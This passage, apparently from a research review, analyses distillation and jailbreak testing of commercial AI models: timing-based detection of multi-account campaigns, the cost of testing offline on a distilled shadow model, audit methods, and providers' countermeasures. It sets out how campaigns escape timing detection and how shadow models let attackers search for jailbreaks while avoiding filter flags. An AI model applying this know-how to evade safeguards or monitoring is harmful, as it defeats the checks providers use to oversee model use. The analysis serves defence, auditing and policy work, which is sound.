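To find the rest of a campaign, the provider starts with a few seed accounts it has already identified. It then checks whether any other account tends to be busy when the seed accounts are idle, to start just after the seed accounts' answers end, or to be busy at the same time as they are. To decide which of these patterns to trust, it hides each seed account in turn and checks which pattern it could have used to find that account.

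Khilar reports the results as AUC, here the chance that a campaign account ranks above an unrelated one. Starting from 20% of the accounts, the method reached an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four kinds of dispatcher. This held both among 742 accounts on a test system and when Khilar added simulated campaigns to three one-hour records of real traffic with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. That traffic came from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. The method did worse on other dispatchers, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.81 on the test system, and did no better than guessing on programs that kept one account for a whole task.

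Twenty minutes is quick enough to be useful, since Anthropic says its own classifiers often take up to two hours to ban a distillation account. But even with a high AUC, many unrelated accounts can rank above those in the campaign. With 3,000 unrelated accounts and an AUC of 0.95, an average of 150 of them rank above a given campaign account. In a smaller test with an AUC of 0.97, Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the campaign contained, and 72% of them belonged to the campaign. If a provider had banned every account on that list, 28% of the bans would have been wrong.

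### Legitimate groups and the limits of timing

A company that splits a queue of work among several of its own accounts also uses a dispatcher. Khilar included such a case in the tests, and it looked exactly like a campaign. The provider can tell that accounts share a program, but it needs other evidence to determine what the program is for.

This matters most when the provider searches all its traffic without a seed, because legitimate groups can outnumber campaigns just as innocent accounts outnumber attackers. With ten legitimate groups for every campaign, a search that flags every group is right only 9% of the time. Real traffic from Chutes contained coordinated groups. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests. If a program had assigned the requests at random, the counts would typically have varied by about 14 either way. The chance of random assignment producing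 such even counts is about 1 in 10³⁰, so something was almost certainly dealing out the requests in rotation. Khilar found 56 accounts with the same pattern in another hour. Nobody outside the service can tell who ran these groups, and they may have been legitimate.

Searching without a seed also failed to find the simulated campaigns that Khilar had added to the Chutes traffic, although it had worked well among simulated customers. Search time grows in proportion to the number of accounts. For a busy campaign among 100,000 accounts, the estimate from simulated traffic was 3.4 hours. Searching real traffic took about 2.8 times as long as predicted, which would raise that estimate to about 9.5 hours.

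A campaign leaves no timing pattern if each worker always uses its own account. Its records then look exactly like those of unrelated customers who run long jobs, so no timing test can separate the two. In simulations with few workers and tight account limits, an operator who hid this way kept 55% to 61% of the campaign's normal speed. With looser limits, hiding barely slowed the campaign. A campaign that disguised both its queries and its timing would escape both of Khilar's methods.

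A provider can also actively test whether accounts are linked. It delays the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second and checks whether queries on other accounts then start late too. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate exactly how likely the result would be by chance. In live tests, this method linked separate halves of several campaigns and added an average of 76 milliseconds to each answer, but it failed when the workers didn't send their next query promptly. Khilar had earlier proposed slowing a suspected group at random times to see whether its work moved to other accounts. In simulations, that flagged every campaign that moved its work, but also 82% to 98% of harmless teams with backup accounts.

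The live timing tests used a very small language model on one graphics processor, and all the campaigns were synthetic. Khilar recorded 68 predictions beforehand, and 52 held. One of the predictions that held on the real traffic was that the search from a seed would succeed.

Both studies simulated copying, but the timing method ignores the text of the queries, so it could also work against someone who spreads a search for attacks over many accounts. The search would probably trigger the provider's content filter on at least some of those accounts. The provider could then start from the flagged accounts to find the others, including accounts that never sent a flagged query.

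## When does working offline save money or avoid alarms?

If a provider flags queries and closes accounts, testing its model directly costs more than the listed price. Testers also have a reason to work offline, where the provider can't see what they do. To predict which method a tester will choose, the provider has to compare the cost of each.

Direct testing costs

N × (p + f × c)

where N is the number of queries, p is the price of one, f is the share that the provider's filters flag, and c is the average loss per flagged query. If the provider closes an account after a number of flags, c is the value of the account divided by that number.

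Offline testing costs

B + N × g + V × (p + f × c)

B is the cost of obtaining the shadow model, including any queries to the target and the risk of getting caught while collecting its answers. Each local test costs g, and V is the number of final tries on the target. If each input that works on the shadow model has an independent probability t of working on the target, the tester needs an average of V = 1/t tries to find one that does.

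Both formulas give the cost of finding one working input, and the comparison assumes that a direct tester must try the whole list to find it.

### A worked example

The values in this example are invented, although the query price p matches the earlier price of a short query to Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tester has 25,000 inputs and pays $0.003 per query. Filters flag half of the queries, and each flag costs $1, as it would if a $10 account lasted for ten flags. The shadow model costs $209, which is $200 for training plus $9 for 3,000 queries to collect the target's answers. A local test costs $0.0005, the price of one second on a graphics processor at $1.80 an hour.

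| | Direct | Offline, t = 1/20 | Offline, t = 1/5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test queries to the target | 25,000 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Flagged queries | 12,500 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Price of those test queries | $75 | $0.06 | $15 |
| Loss from flags | $12,500 | $10 | $2,500 |
| Shadow model and local tests | none | $221.50 | $221.50 |
| Total | $12,575 | about $232 | about $2,737 |

Tokens make up 0.6% of the cost of querying the model directly, and flags make up the rest. A shadow model would cut the total cost by 78% even if its inputs transferred only once in 5,000 tries.

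The last column is optimistic, because the tester would need 5,000 inputs that work on the shadow model, and in the earlier example only 500 of the 25,000 did. With 500 final tries, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, the chance of even one success is under 10%.

The figure of 1/t is also only an average. A tester who wants to be 95% sure of a success needs about three times as many tries, which raises the totals to about $251 and $7,755.

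Transfers are unlikely to be independent. Inputs from one search often exploit the same weakness, and if the target doesn't have it, they all fail. If each input has a 1/20 chance of transferring, twenty independent inputs have a 64% chance of at least one success, but twenty variations on a single trick have only about a 5% chance if they all work or all fail.

### When direct testing is cheaper

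Rearranging the two formulas shows that offline work saves money when

B + N × g < (N − V) × (p + f × c)

The left side is the cost of getting and running the shadow model, $221.50 in the example. The right side is what the tester saves by not sending N − V queries to the target.

If flags cost nothing, the right side can't exceed $75, so direct testing is cheaper at any transfer rate. Offline work becomes cheaper once a flag costs about 1.2 cents at a transfer rate of 1/20, or 1.6 cents at 1/5,000. If a flag costs $1, offline work is cheaper once filters flag 0.6% to 0.8% of queries. Whether a shadow model is worth having therefore depends on how often queries are flagged and what each flag costs, while the transfer rate mostly affects how much the model saves.

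Direct testing is also cheaper when the list of inputs is short. If each flag costs $1 and the transfer rate is 1/20, the tester needs at least 436 inputs to recover the cost of the shadow model. At a transfer rate of 1/5,000, the tester needs about 5,400.

A shadow model wastes money when the target is weak, as it does when the list is short. If one input in 100 worked on the target, a direct tester would find one after about 100 queries and spend $50, including the cost of flags, compared with $209 for a shadow model.

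Token prices can still matter when queries are expensive. A query to Claude Fable 5.2 with a 2,000-token answer costs $0.084, so 25,000 of them cost $2,100 before counting any flags. Offline testing at a transfer rate of 1/20 would cost about $579, even if the longer answers made local tests ten times as expensive. With very short answers, the shadow model can cost more than the queries, as it did in the runs by Sitawarin and colleagues.

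### Which terms the provider can change

A provider sets p, influences f and c through its filters and its rules on closing accounts, and can raise B by making its answers harder to collect. It has no influence on g. The table shows what each change does to the totals in the example:

| Change | Direct | Offline, t = 1/20 | Offline, t = 1/5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12,575 | $232 | $2,737 |
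| Price per query ten times as high | $13,250 | $313 | $2,953 |
| Filters flag every query | $25,075 | $242 | $5,237 |
| Loss per flag ten times as high | $125,075 | $322 | $25,237 |
| Shadow model ten times as expensive | $12,575 | $2,113 | $4,618 |

Raising prices achieves almost nothing and makes every customer pay more. Raising the loss per flag makes direct testing ten times as expensive but adds only $90 to the costs of a tester with a good shadow model, so the amount saved by moving offline grows from about $12,300 to about $124,800. A provider that only tightens its ban rules may therefore see fewer suspicious queries without being any safer.

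Harsh penalties do hurt a tester whose shadow model is poor, because that tester still has to send thousands of final tries. These penalties work best when the transfer rate is low. A provider can lower that rate by training refusals differently from the public models, running filters that those models lack, and fixing weaknesses it shares with them. It can look for shared weaknesses itself, since anyone can download open-weight models. Building a commercial product on publicly available weights raises the transfer rate.

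Raising B is the remaining option. Anthropic, for example, encrypts Claude's reasoning and has changed how its API handles conversations that a customer has edited, to stop people from collecting that reasoning as training data.

The provider can also set different terms for different people. If it exempts approved researchers from penalties, c falls to zero for them, and they can test all 25,000 inputs directly for $75. The red-teamers in Anthropic's bounty programme didn't pay for their queries, so they had no financial reason to use a shadow model, and Anthropic could see everything they tried.

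### What a flag costs

The $1 loss per flag is the least certain value in the example, because providers don't publish how many flags an account can get before they close it. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, measure the loss in accounts instead of dollars. Their example is an attacker who posts images on the social network X to learn which ones its explicit-content filter allows.

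An X account can make 2,400 posts a day, and Salmani and colleagues estimate that X suspends it after 5 to 10 violations. If suspension takes 10 violations, each flagged post uses up a tenth of an account. An unflagged post uses up 1/2,400 of one if the attacker opens a new account on reaching the daily limit. A flagged post therefore uses up 240 times as much of an account as an unflagged one. The ratio is similar for the invented values above, where a flagged query costs $1.003 and an unflagged one costs $0.003.

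In an ordinary search, X would flag about half of the posts, so an account would last about 20 posts. Some searches are designed to avoid flags, but they need around a million unflagged posts for every 100 flagged ones. The 100 flagged posts use up 10 accounts and the million unflagged posts use up about 400, so counting only flags would miss almost all of the accounts used.

The figure of 400 depends on the attacker being in a hurry. A patient attacker could send a million posts from a single account in about 14 months. Language-model providers also have much looser rate limits than X, so an unflagged query there costs little more than its tokens. But avoiding flags saves money only if it doesn't take too many extra queries. A million queries at $0.003 each cost $3,000, while 100 flags at $1 each cost $100.

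*How much does an army of bots cost?* (The Star, 2025) reports that passing X's phone verification costs an average of $0.10 on the market for fake accounts. If an account lasts for ten flags, each flag costs one cent, slightly below the break-even point of 1.2 cents. In the main example, direct testing would then cost $200 and offline testing about $222.

One cent is probably too low for an account with a language-model provider. Phone verification is only part of the cost, and a paid API account also needs a working payment method and some history before it gets high limits. According to the University of Cambridge, which tracks the verification market, verification is cheaper in the US and UK than in countries where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID.

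Some testers also lose more from a ban than others. An attacker with a supply of disposable accounts loses a few cents when the provider closes one, but a university group with a single account in its own name may lose months of work. Bans therefore give the university group a much stronger reason to work offline than they give the attacker.

### How much of the work stays hidden

The provider can't see local tests, but it can see what comes before and after them.

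The 3,000 queries used to collect the example shadow model's training data would fill two of the 1,500-query windows in Liu and colleagues' test. That test caught every window that consisted entirely of copying queries. TechInformed reports that Anthropic says it detected a larger collection, MiniMax's campaign, while the campaign was still running. Detection at that point stops further collection, but the operator keeps the answers already obtained.

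B should include the risk of detection, calculated as the probability of getting caught times the resulting loss. If each flag costs $1, offline testing at a transfer rate of 1/20 saves over $12,000, so even a large risk would be worth taking. If each flag costs two cents, the saving is only $103, and a 10% chance of losing a $1,000 account would cancel nearly all of it.

An attacker can collect training data for a shadow model without asking suspicious questions. Mu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, trained a local copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless data and report 80% success with an average of 1.5 detectable queries per test case. That average excludes the harmless queries needed to train the copy, which a monitor could still detect by looking at an account's traffic as a whole. The target model is also several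 years old.

Using an unmodified open-weight model avoids the distillation stage, but the model may match the target less well, so the tester may need more final tries. At $0.503 per try, spending $209 on distillation is worthwhile only if it saves at least 416 tries. Raising the transfer rate from 1/500 to 1/50 would save 450 tries, but raising it from 1/50 to 1/20 would save only 30, or about $15. If public models already transfer reasonably well to a provider's system, making its answers harder to collect will do little to prevent this kind of testing.

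The final tries reach the target whichever shadow model the tester uses. At a transfer rate of 1/20, they produce 10 flags on average, which the provider might overlook or treat as grounds for closing the account. At 1/5,000, they produce 2,500 flags on average, so the tester has hardly avoided alarms.

Filters may also flag more than half of the final tries, because the tester has selected inputs that can produce harmful answers. The provider sees only twenty unrelated queries, so it has to rely mostly on its content filter.

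Some attackers use a local model to guide a search that continues on the target. In some tests, this has cut the number of queries by more than 70%. A 70% cut would reduce the 25,000 queries in the example to 7,500, which would still raise 3,750 flags at the same flag rate.

### Saving queries in an audit

If the provider knows about an audit, the auditors only have to weigh the price of queries against the cost of local work. They may still want to send fewer queries because of rate limits, privacy, or data-protection rules that require organisations to process as little personal data as possible, all of which Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) mention in *Audit Me If You Can*. Auditors who repeat a test after every update also pay for its queries each time.

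Hartmann and colleagues developed BAFA, a method that uses local models to measure whether a target works equally well for two groups of people. It measures the gap

gap = AUC for one group − AUC for the other

where AUC, as before, measures how well the target ranks positive examples above negative ones.

BAFA fits two small language models on the auditor's machine. Both must reproduce the target's scores to within 0.01 on every input queried so far. One is fitted to make the gap as large as those scores allow, and the other to make it as small as possible. If the gaps are 0.09 and 0.03, the estimate is 0.06, plus or minus 0.03. BAFA then sends the target the 16 inputs on which the two models disagree most, and repeats the process with the new scores.

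The researchers compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which picks inputs at random while keeping the groups in proportion. They counted the queries each method needed before its average error fell below a chosen limit:

| Audited model | Error limit | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
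| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the top row comes from a classifier that the researchers deliberately made biased, with a gap of about 0.14. Their test of GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, is closer to a real audit. The model read short biographies and scored how likely each person was to be a professor, and the researchers compared its results for men and women. The saving in this test was about fivefold at the strict limit.

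The looser limit is a weak test for GPT-4.1-mini because the true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who reported a gap of zero would have been within 0.05 without sending any queries.

BAFA's local models don't have to be faithful copies, because BAFA uses them to choose the next queries. In the same study, a local model needed roughly 500 to 750 queries to imitate its target reliably, more than any BAFA audit in the table used. But a poor match makes the results less trustworthy. For the hate-speech classifier, the true gap lay between BAFA's two bounds at least 95% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, which is much larger than the local models and built differently, the gap lay between the bounds only 33% to 37% of the time, although the misses were usually small. BAFA was also less accurate than simple sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries.

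The local computation can cost more than the queries it saves. The researchers' 196 runs took 828 hours on graphics processors, or 17 to 40 seconds for each query to the target. On GPT-4.1-mini at the strict limit, about 1.6 hours of local computation would save 1,408 queries, worth $4.22 at $0.003 each. The auditor would save money only if the processor cost less than about $2.60 an hour. At the looser limit, 42 minutes of computation would save 19 cents. BAFA makes more sense for an auditor who can't send more queries than for one who wants to save money.

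Developers face a similar choice when they adapt a commercial model to a particular task. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2026) describes a local stand-in, trained on a small set of the target's outputs, that replaces most further queries. The method cut API queries to 1.38%, apparently of the number sent by methods that query throughout, with similar or better accuracy. It also did much better than methods that never queried the API, so a few hundred well-chosen queries may be far more useful than none.

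A researcher cannot get the target's internal values by querying it, no matter how many queries they send. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) examine when an open model can stand in for a closed one in research that needs those values.

### Better questions instead of a shadow model

An auditor can also use local computation to design better queries, without imitating the target. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) tests whether a model still relies on information that its developer was supposed to remove. For example, if a bank removes applicants' locations from the inputs to a model that predicts loan repayment, the model may still rely on location through commuting distance, which depends on where an applicant lives.

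CAFÉ first learns from existing data how other inputs, such as commuting distance, change with location. For each test case, it then creates two versions of the applicant, living in different places and with everything else adjusted to match, and sends both to the target:

influence = average of |prediction for one version − prediction for the other|

If the model really ignores location and everything that follows from it, the two predictions are always the same and the influence is zero.

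A full CAFÉ audit of 240 test cases took between 6,240 and 31,200 queries. SHAP, a widely used method for estimating how much each input contributes to a prediction, needed about 2.5 million for the same cases. At $0.003 a query, CAFÉ would cost $19 to $94 and SHAP $7,500.

SHAP used more queries than CAFÉ but was less accurate. Mazhar and Galhotra built 120 models that still depended on the removed information and 30 that didn't. CAFÉ identified all of them correctly. SHAP missed a quarter of the 120, including every one whose developer had only deleted the input and retrained. SHAP changes one input while keeping the others fixed, so it can't detect an influence that passes through commuting distance.

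The cheapest check in the study used 480 queries to compare how often the model gave a positive prediction to different groups. It found at most 18% of the failures on either of the two benchmarks, and on one of them it also wrongly flagged 40% of the models that had passed. An auditor who chose a method by query count alone would have saved a few dollars but gotten unreliable results.

CAFÉ's numbers don't apply directly to language models. The audited models were small, worked on tables or images, and could answer thousands of queries in under a second on a laptop. CAFÉ also relies on identical queries getting identical answers. If the answers vary at random, as a chatbot's often do, CAFÉ can wrongly flag a model unless it stores the first answer and reuses it. With text, the auditor also has to decide what else in a document should change when one fact about a person changes, which Mazhar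 and Galhotra describe as an open problem.

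## What do providers' countermeasures cost, and who pays?

Most measures that make a model harder to copy or attack also have drawbacks for the provider and its honest customers. In the most recent large example, dated 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reports that new measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect from Claude by around 90% to 99%.

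The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before its answer. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic considers this text more valuable to distillers than the answers. The company limits where records of the reasoning can go and runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract them. It can ban accounts that keep trying, cap their usage and charge them for some blocked requests.

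The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, which is equivalent to the 90% to 99% reduction. Anthropic measured this on its own platform, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that it isn't an independent audit. A provider can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure excludes any campaign that escaped detection. Anthropic says it has not yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new measures. It doesn't know how long they will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

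The count also leaves out ordinary answers, which may be all someone needs to distil a shadow model. Gudibande and colleagues trained their imitations of ChatGPT on finished answers alone. The October measures could therefore make it much harder to copy how Claude solves problems while barely changing the cost of copying which requests it refuses.

### Limits on reasoning records

Claude's API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. For affected accounts, the API now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are unchanged since Claude produced the reasoning, and returns an error if they aren't.

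Honest developers also edit conversations, most often to replace old messages with a summary when a conversation gets long. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives them a choice between changing their software to use Anthropic's own tools for such edits and letting the API drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping it can significantly increase output. If Claude wrote 2,000 extra tokens as a result, the request would cost two cents more on Sonnet 5.5. That increase alone is nearly seven times the price of the short query in earlier examples.

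On the newest models, only the account that created a reasoning record, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue collected conversations from a new account. But if a programmer switches accounts mid-session, the next reply they get is also slower and uses more tokens.

The countermeasures also benefit customers. If a transcript leaks, an outsider can't use another account to extract the private information in its reasoning. Unedited conversations make better use of prompt caching, which lowers customers' bills.

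At first, the burden fell mostly on new customers. On Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the rule against editing applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone.

### What a 0.1% error rate means

Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If this is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier wrongly blocks, then out of ten million such requests it blocks up to

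10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

When distillers are rare, even this low rate can mean that most blocked requests are legitimate. The errors are probably also concentrated among a few customers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common causes of a block, such as a prompt that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" section before its answer. Developers have long written prompts like this to get better answers from older models. A company whose software includes such an instruction could have far more than one in a thousand of its requests blocked.

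The provider also has to pay for the computing power the classifier uses, or pass that cost on. Anthropic's related classifiers against dangerous content give an idea of the amount. An early version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*. That would be 38,000 extra refusals in ten million requests, although some of them may have been correct.

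The exchange classifier from the bounty programme cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic moved to the two-stage design to reduce this overhead, according to its *next generation constitutional classifiers*. The two-stage classifier against distillation presumably saves money in the same way.

Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. A per-request error rate doesn't show how many of those accounts belonged to innocent customers.

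Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Sonnet 5.5's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $2 million if all were input and $10 million if all were output. Anthropic might never have received some of that money, because resellers often pay with stolen cards.

### Charges for blocked requests

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. Whether a customer pays depends on the reason for the block:

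| Reason for the block | Charged? | Legitimate work that can also trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Yes | Prompts that ask for reasoning in the answer |
| Helping to develop competing AI models | Yes | Machine-learning work |
| Biological harm | Yes | Life-science research |
| Cyber harm | No | Security work |
| Other harms | No | Various |

Anthropic says it charges in the categories where it measures few false positives. This suggests its cyber filter makes more mistakes, though Anthropic doesn't give a rate for each category. If a classifier stops an answer partway, the customer pays for the input and the output already sent, whatever the reason. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* shows the company charged for such partial output before September.

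A blocked request with 500 input tokens costs a tenth of a cent on Sonnet 5.5. At this price, the more than 12,000 requests that one lab used to probe the protections on Claude's reasoning would have cost about $12 if Claude's classifiers had blocked them all. If each request had included a 100,000-token conversation, they would have cost $2,400 without caching. The charge therefore does little to deter short requests, but it is a stronger deterrent to distillers who send long conversations.

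It also costs honest customers little. If the classifier wrongly blocked 10,000 short requests, the customers who sent them would pay $10 in total. They lose more from not getting an answer. They can have the API retry a blocked request on another model, but in the charged categories they pay for both attempts, and both count towards their rate limits. After a retry, the API may send later messages in the conversation straight to the other model for about an hour. When a request is blocked for reasoning extraction, Anthropic doesn't recommend another model, and the developer has to change the prompt.

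Google may have begun charging for refusals too, though the evidence is one customer's post on its developer forum, not a published policy. *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests* reports that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts free of charge. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the post, the service adds a hidden safety instruction, lets the model write a refusal and bills the customer for both.

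### Making the customer's computer work

A provider can also require extra computation from its customers. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives each answer. The puzzles get harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model.

When a query arrives, the server estimates how much the answer would reveal and adds this to the customer's running total. It then sends a puzzle whose difficulty depends on the total. The customer's computer solves the puzzle, and the server checks the solution before releasing the answer.

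The puzzle is a version of HashCash, a method that Bitcoin also uses. The server sends a string of text, and the customer's computer has to find an ending for it. A standard function turns the completed text into a string of zeros and ones called a hash, which must begin with k zeros. Since there is no known shortcut, the computer tries one ending after another, and on average it needs

2^k attempts

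The server needs only one calculation to check the customer's answer to a puzzle. Each additional zero the puzzle requires doubles the customer's work, so adding six or seven zeros makes the puzzle about 100 times as hard.

To estimate how much an answer reveals about its training data, the provider trains a group of "teacher" models on that data and has them vote on each query. The answer reveals little if nearly all of them agree and more if they disagree. Teachers tend to agree on an ordinary photograph of a cat and to disagree on the odd pictures that many copying methods use.

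Dziedzic and colleagues tested the method on four datasets against eight ways of copying a model. The attackers' totals rose up to seven times as fast as those of simulated legitimate customers. The puzzles multiplied attackers' computing effort by up to 100 and legitimate customers' by up to two. The answers stayed the same, so customers lost no accuracy.

If a service normally takes a tenth of a second per answer, as Amazon's did in 2016, an honest customer would wait up to two tenths of a second and an attacker up to ten seconds. Sending 10,000 queries one after another would then take the attacker up to 28 hours instead of 17 minutes, which would be annoying but probably wouldn't stop the attack.

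The results for legitimate customers are also optimistic, because Dziedzic and colleagues simulated those customers with random pictures of the kind the model had been trained to recognise. A real customer with unusual pictures would get harder puzzles. Because the server keeps a separate total for each customer, a campaign that spread its queries across accounts would get easier puzzles unless the provider could link those accounts.

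The puzzles also burden some users more than others. A company with a data centre would hardly notice the extra computing, while someone using an old phone might. The method would also be hard to apply to a chatbot, because the teachers vote on a label from a fixed list, and a chatbot writes free text.

### Returning less information

A provider can put less in each answer rather than charge more for it. If it withholds token probabilities, for example, a tester has to buy longer answers. If the search with 256,000 short queries needed 200 tokens per answer instead of one, its cost on Sonnet 5.5 would rise from about $28 to about $538.

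How much it helps to withhold a classifier's raw scores depends on what data the person copying it has. In the overview by Dziedzic and colleagues, an attacker with suitable pictures can copy a small image classifier with fewer than 10,000 queries, using only the labels. An attacker with only artificial pictures needs the raw scores and 2 million to 20 million queries. Withholding the scores therefore most hinders the attacker who was already the slowest and easiest to notice.

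Withholding probabilities or scores from attackers also withholds them from honest users. Developers use probabilities to judge how certain a model is. Auditors need scores for query-saving methods such as BAFA, so they might send more queries if a provider returned only labels.

Some providers also hide their models' reasoning. Google quickly went from showing users Gemini's reasoning to hiding it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Early research on how models reason had used Gemini's visible reasoning, so the change took a source of data away from researchers who weren't copying the model.

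### Identity checks and exemptions

A provider that knows who its customers are can give some of them more freedom. In 2025, Anthropic said it lets some users access models whose output isn't restricted by its classifiers for dangerous content. A vetted biologist can work without constant refusals while the provider keeps strict filters for everyone else.

Judging by prices on the phone-verification market, identity checks also make each new account more expensive for an attacker. But a distiller who pays a reseller doesn't have to pass the check personally.

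Providers' checks take up legitimate customers' time and reduce their privacy. The checks also favour people who are easy to vet, such as staff at a well-known university, over a student or independent researcher who may have equally good reasons to test the model.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

All the refusals in the table above tell the customer that something was blocked. In June 2026, Anthropic tried a safeguard that did not. In the 319-page safety document it released with Claude Fable 5, users found a passage about requests for help with advanced AI development. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the service would pass some of these requests to a less capable model without telling the user.

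Anthropic argued that "[v]isible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could target fewer requests, so the company could release the model quickly and with very few false positives. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes this explanation from the company's account for developers.

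The prices above give this argument some support. If a classifier visibly blocks a request before the model writes anything, the tester learns the result and pays for the input at most. If the service silently gives a worse answer, the tester has to buy the whole answer and judge its quality. With 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, the whole answer costs 21 times as much as a refusal for which the input is charged, not counting the work of judging.

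But honest users would have had the same difficulty. A researcher who ran a benchmark on Fable 5 could have measured a mixture of two models without knowing it, like a tester who buys from a dishonest reseller. Customers also couldn't have reported errors they didn't notice, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim about false positives.

By contrast, a mistake from the same week was visible to the user, who could write about it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question later got a normal response.

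Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the lab with the best model should stop using it for its own frontier research and give everyone else access. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Anthropic reversed the policy within days and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. The company kept the restriction, partly because its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems. It also said it didn't want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips, and that the restriction left most coding and machine-learning work unaffected.

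This improved openness, but it didn't settle who pays for blocked requests. Customers now pay for them in some categories, including help with competing AI models. A researcher whom the classifier wrongly flags will know about the block and be charged for it.

### What outside researchers may do

Anthropic's terms restrict training on Claude's answers and using Claude to help build competing systems, and they prohibit what the company calls illicit distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this from authorised distillation, which companies use to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. It defines adversarial distillation as using a model's outputs to copy its capabilities, often against the developer's terms or licence.

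If a university group distills a shadow model from Claude only for safety research and never releases it, the model hardly competes with Claude. But the group has to collect training answers in the same way as a company building a rival product, and Claude's classifiers can't determine the purpose from the queries. Even groups that only run benchmarks can look like distillers. A careful group would ask for permission first or use an unmodified open-weight model.

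*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that major AI companies' terms, and the way the companies enforce them, discourage good-faith safety research. It proposes that developers commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect public-interest researchers from being sued, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts.

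The technical part would remove the loss from each flagged query, and so most of the financial reason to work offline. The legal part matters even to a researcher who can easily replace an account, because a lawsuit costs far more than an account.

Under the proposal, the provider must still recognise good-faith researchers. If claiming to be one is enough to avoid a ban, a distiller can do the same, and the protection weakens the provider's defences. If the provider vets each applicant instead, it decides who may look for faults in its own product. An independent body could do the vetting, but it would need money and access to sensitive information.

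Some testers have since received similar protection, including the red-teamers in Anthropic's bounty programme and the users with unrestricted output, but in both cases the company chooses whom to invite.

Anthropic's revised usage policy, in force from 12 November 2026, gives researchers a narrower protection. It bans sustained and needless cruelty towards the company's models but exempts "model testing and research", as Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports. The exemption applies only to that rule, so it doesn't permit a researcher to train on Claude's answers or look for ways past its filters.

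Others want governments to enforce limits on copying that providers can't enforce through terms of service. An article in Just Security, written before the October measures, argues that industry's technical defences have not been enough and calls for sanctions and trade restrictions on the Chinese companies responsible. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask first how much distillation contributes to the threat. The answer also matters to outside researchers, because rules written for industrial copying could make small research projects riskier.

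### Tests that never reach the provider

None of these measures affects someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. The classifier and the puzzles run on the provider's servers, and a ban, a usage cap or a charge can only be applied to an account. A tester working offline has no account and sends no requests. The provider's terms don't bind the tester either, because the tester hasn't agreed to them.

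Providers also have ways to prove that somebody copied their model, such as a watermark, a hidden pattern that a copy learns from the model's answers. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that the provider needs at least partial access to the copy to use this evidence. The provider can't examine a copy that an attacker keeps private and uses only to prepare attacks.

Distillation by one company can also make shadow models cheaper for everyone else. Anthropic accuses Zhipu (Z.ai) of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The Tribune reports that the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence has assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If the accusation is true, anyone can now download a model trained partly on the answers of the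 systems they may want to study, without querying those systems.

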